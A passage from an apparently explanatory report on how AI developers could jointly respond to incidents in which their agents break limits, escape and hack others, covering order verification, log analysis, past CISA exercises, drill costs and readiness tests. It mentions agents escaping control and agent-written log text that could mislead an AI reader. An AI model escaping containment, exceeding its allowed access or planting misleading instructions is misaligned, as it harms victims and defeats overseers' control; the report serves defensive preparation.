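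These checks take time, so responders should not apply them equally to every order. A false order to pause an agent wastes some computing time, but a false order to restart it could let it escape again. A responder could therefore pause an agent on one person's order, but should restart it only after two commanders separately confirm the order.

Responders will probably use AI to read the logs, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Alder should avoid using the same model that ran the agents, because it may miss the same things they did or be involved in the incident itself. The logs may also contain text the agents wrote, including instructions that could mislead the model reading them. Analysts can test that model by adding 20 known events to a copy of the log. If it finds only 15, it may be missing about a quarter of similar events, and people should read the most important records themselves.

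### What exercises have covered so far

CISA held the first federal exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario instead of working on real systems. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft facility in Reston, Virginia, to discuss an imaginary cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and look for ways to share information and work together.

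A second exercise later that year tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It mainly explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents and what CISA does with that information.

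Testing a draft before publishing it was sensible, and the participants presumably left knowing whom to call. But in the first exercise, an incident meant a threat to an AI system or to other systems and data connected with it. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, which are defined by their target. People who have practised defending an AI model from hackers may not be ready to stop the model's own agents from hacking someone else. The exercises also focused on sharing information, so they provide little evidence of whether companies could lend one another staff or agree on a plan.

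More recent exercises are hard to judge. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, describe a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour can show executives how hard the decisions are, but it is too short to test a handover between shifts.

Developers also run their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through what might follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare, without treating them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. This planning focuses mainly on the political reaction and educating members of Congress, which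 would not help an engineer who has to stop an agent. The companies may have held better technical drills in private, but none appears to have announced one in which rivals practised a joint response.

### Building up to a realistic drill

Members could start with a tabletop exercise on the Hazel incident. It needs an outside company in Rowan's role, because developers may overestimate how much a victim understands about AI. It should also include the people who can approve a shutdown, instead of assistants guessing what they would decide.

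Next, developers should test the equipment in a hands-on drill. Staff could place a harmless program in a sealed network and have it imitate an agent that breaks its limits. Responders would then have to find it, disconnect it and give a rival's analysts access to the logs. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where an unexpected action could not harm critical systems. Developers should heed this limit, since several of the incidents of 2026 began as tests.

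A drill for the full 76 people on one 12-hour shift would cost $136,800 at $150 an hour. If eight developers split the cost of two drills a year, each would pay $34,200 a year. Taking a day away from the work of people who are already busy may be a bigger obstacle than the money, so members could hold smaller drills more often and save the full drill for problems that only appear with many people.

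*Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) describes exercises which revealed that the documented reporting process was missing contacts, including people outside the organisation. It also recommends checking whether staff recall lists are up to date. These problems are mundane and easy to fix, but a wrong phone number could have delayed Alder's response more than any technical weakness.

### Measuring readiness

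Members need measurable results from a drill to know whether they could respond to an incident, but many drills end with participants simply agreeing that they learned a lot. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) suggests recording how long decisions took, whether containment worked, how it affected the service and whether partners received evidence they could use. In the commentary's example, a security team detects an attacker but does not know who can approve disabling an account, and its warning to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs to act. The team that built the detection system might still call this a success, so participants should define success before the drill begins.

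The following tests use the response times proposed for members where these exist. The other limits are starting points.

| Test | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Call every duty officer at 3 a.m. without warning | The officer or a deputy answers within 30 minutes |
| Run a harmless program that breaks an agent's limits | The automatic rule disconnects it within a minute |
| Report an attack by unknown agents | Every developer checks its running tests and replies within four hours |
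| Request five log analysts from a rival | They have opened the right logs within 12 hours |
| Disable the usual email and chat | The commanders are using the backup channel within 15 minutes |
| Send a practice warning to an outside company | Its staff can find the affected machine without asking for more information |
| Send a false order to restart an agent | Nobody carries it out |

A joint response can fail even if each member is fairly reliable. If duty officers at three companies each answer 90 percent of calls, all three will answer only about 73 percent of the time. If each officer has a deputy who is just as reliable and misses calls for unrelated reasons, each company will answer 99 percent of the time, and all three about 97 percent. A phone network failure could still prevent both an officer and their deputy from answering, so the two should use different networks.

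A few good results don't prove much, since an officer who misses one call in five still has about an 11 percent chance of answering ten in a row. Members should keep testing, with new scenarios so that people cannot rely on remembered answers, and with similar difficulty so that results can be compared over time.

After each drill or incident, the participants should hold an after-action review. Companies will probably speak more frankly about a drill than about a real incident that could lead to a lawsuit.

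The review should give each problem an owner and a deadline, and FedScoop recommends repeating the relevant test after each fix. For example, if Rowan's dispatcher hung up on the first call, rewriting the script solves the problem only if another dispatcher, who has not heard about the drill, stays on the line when the call is repeated.
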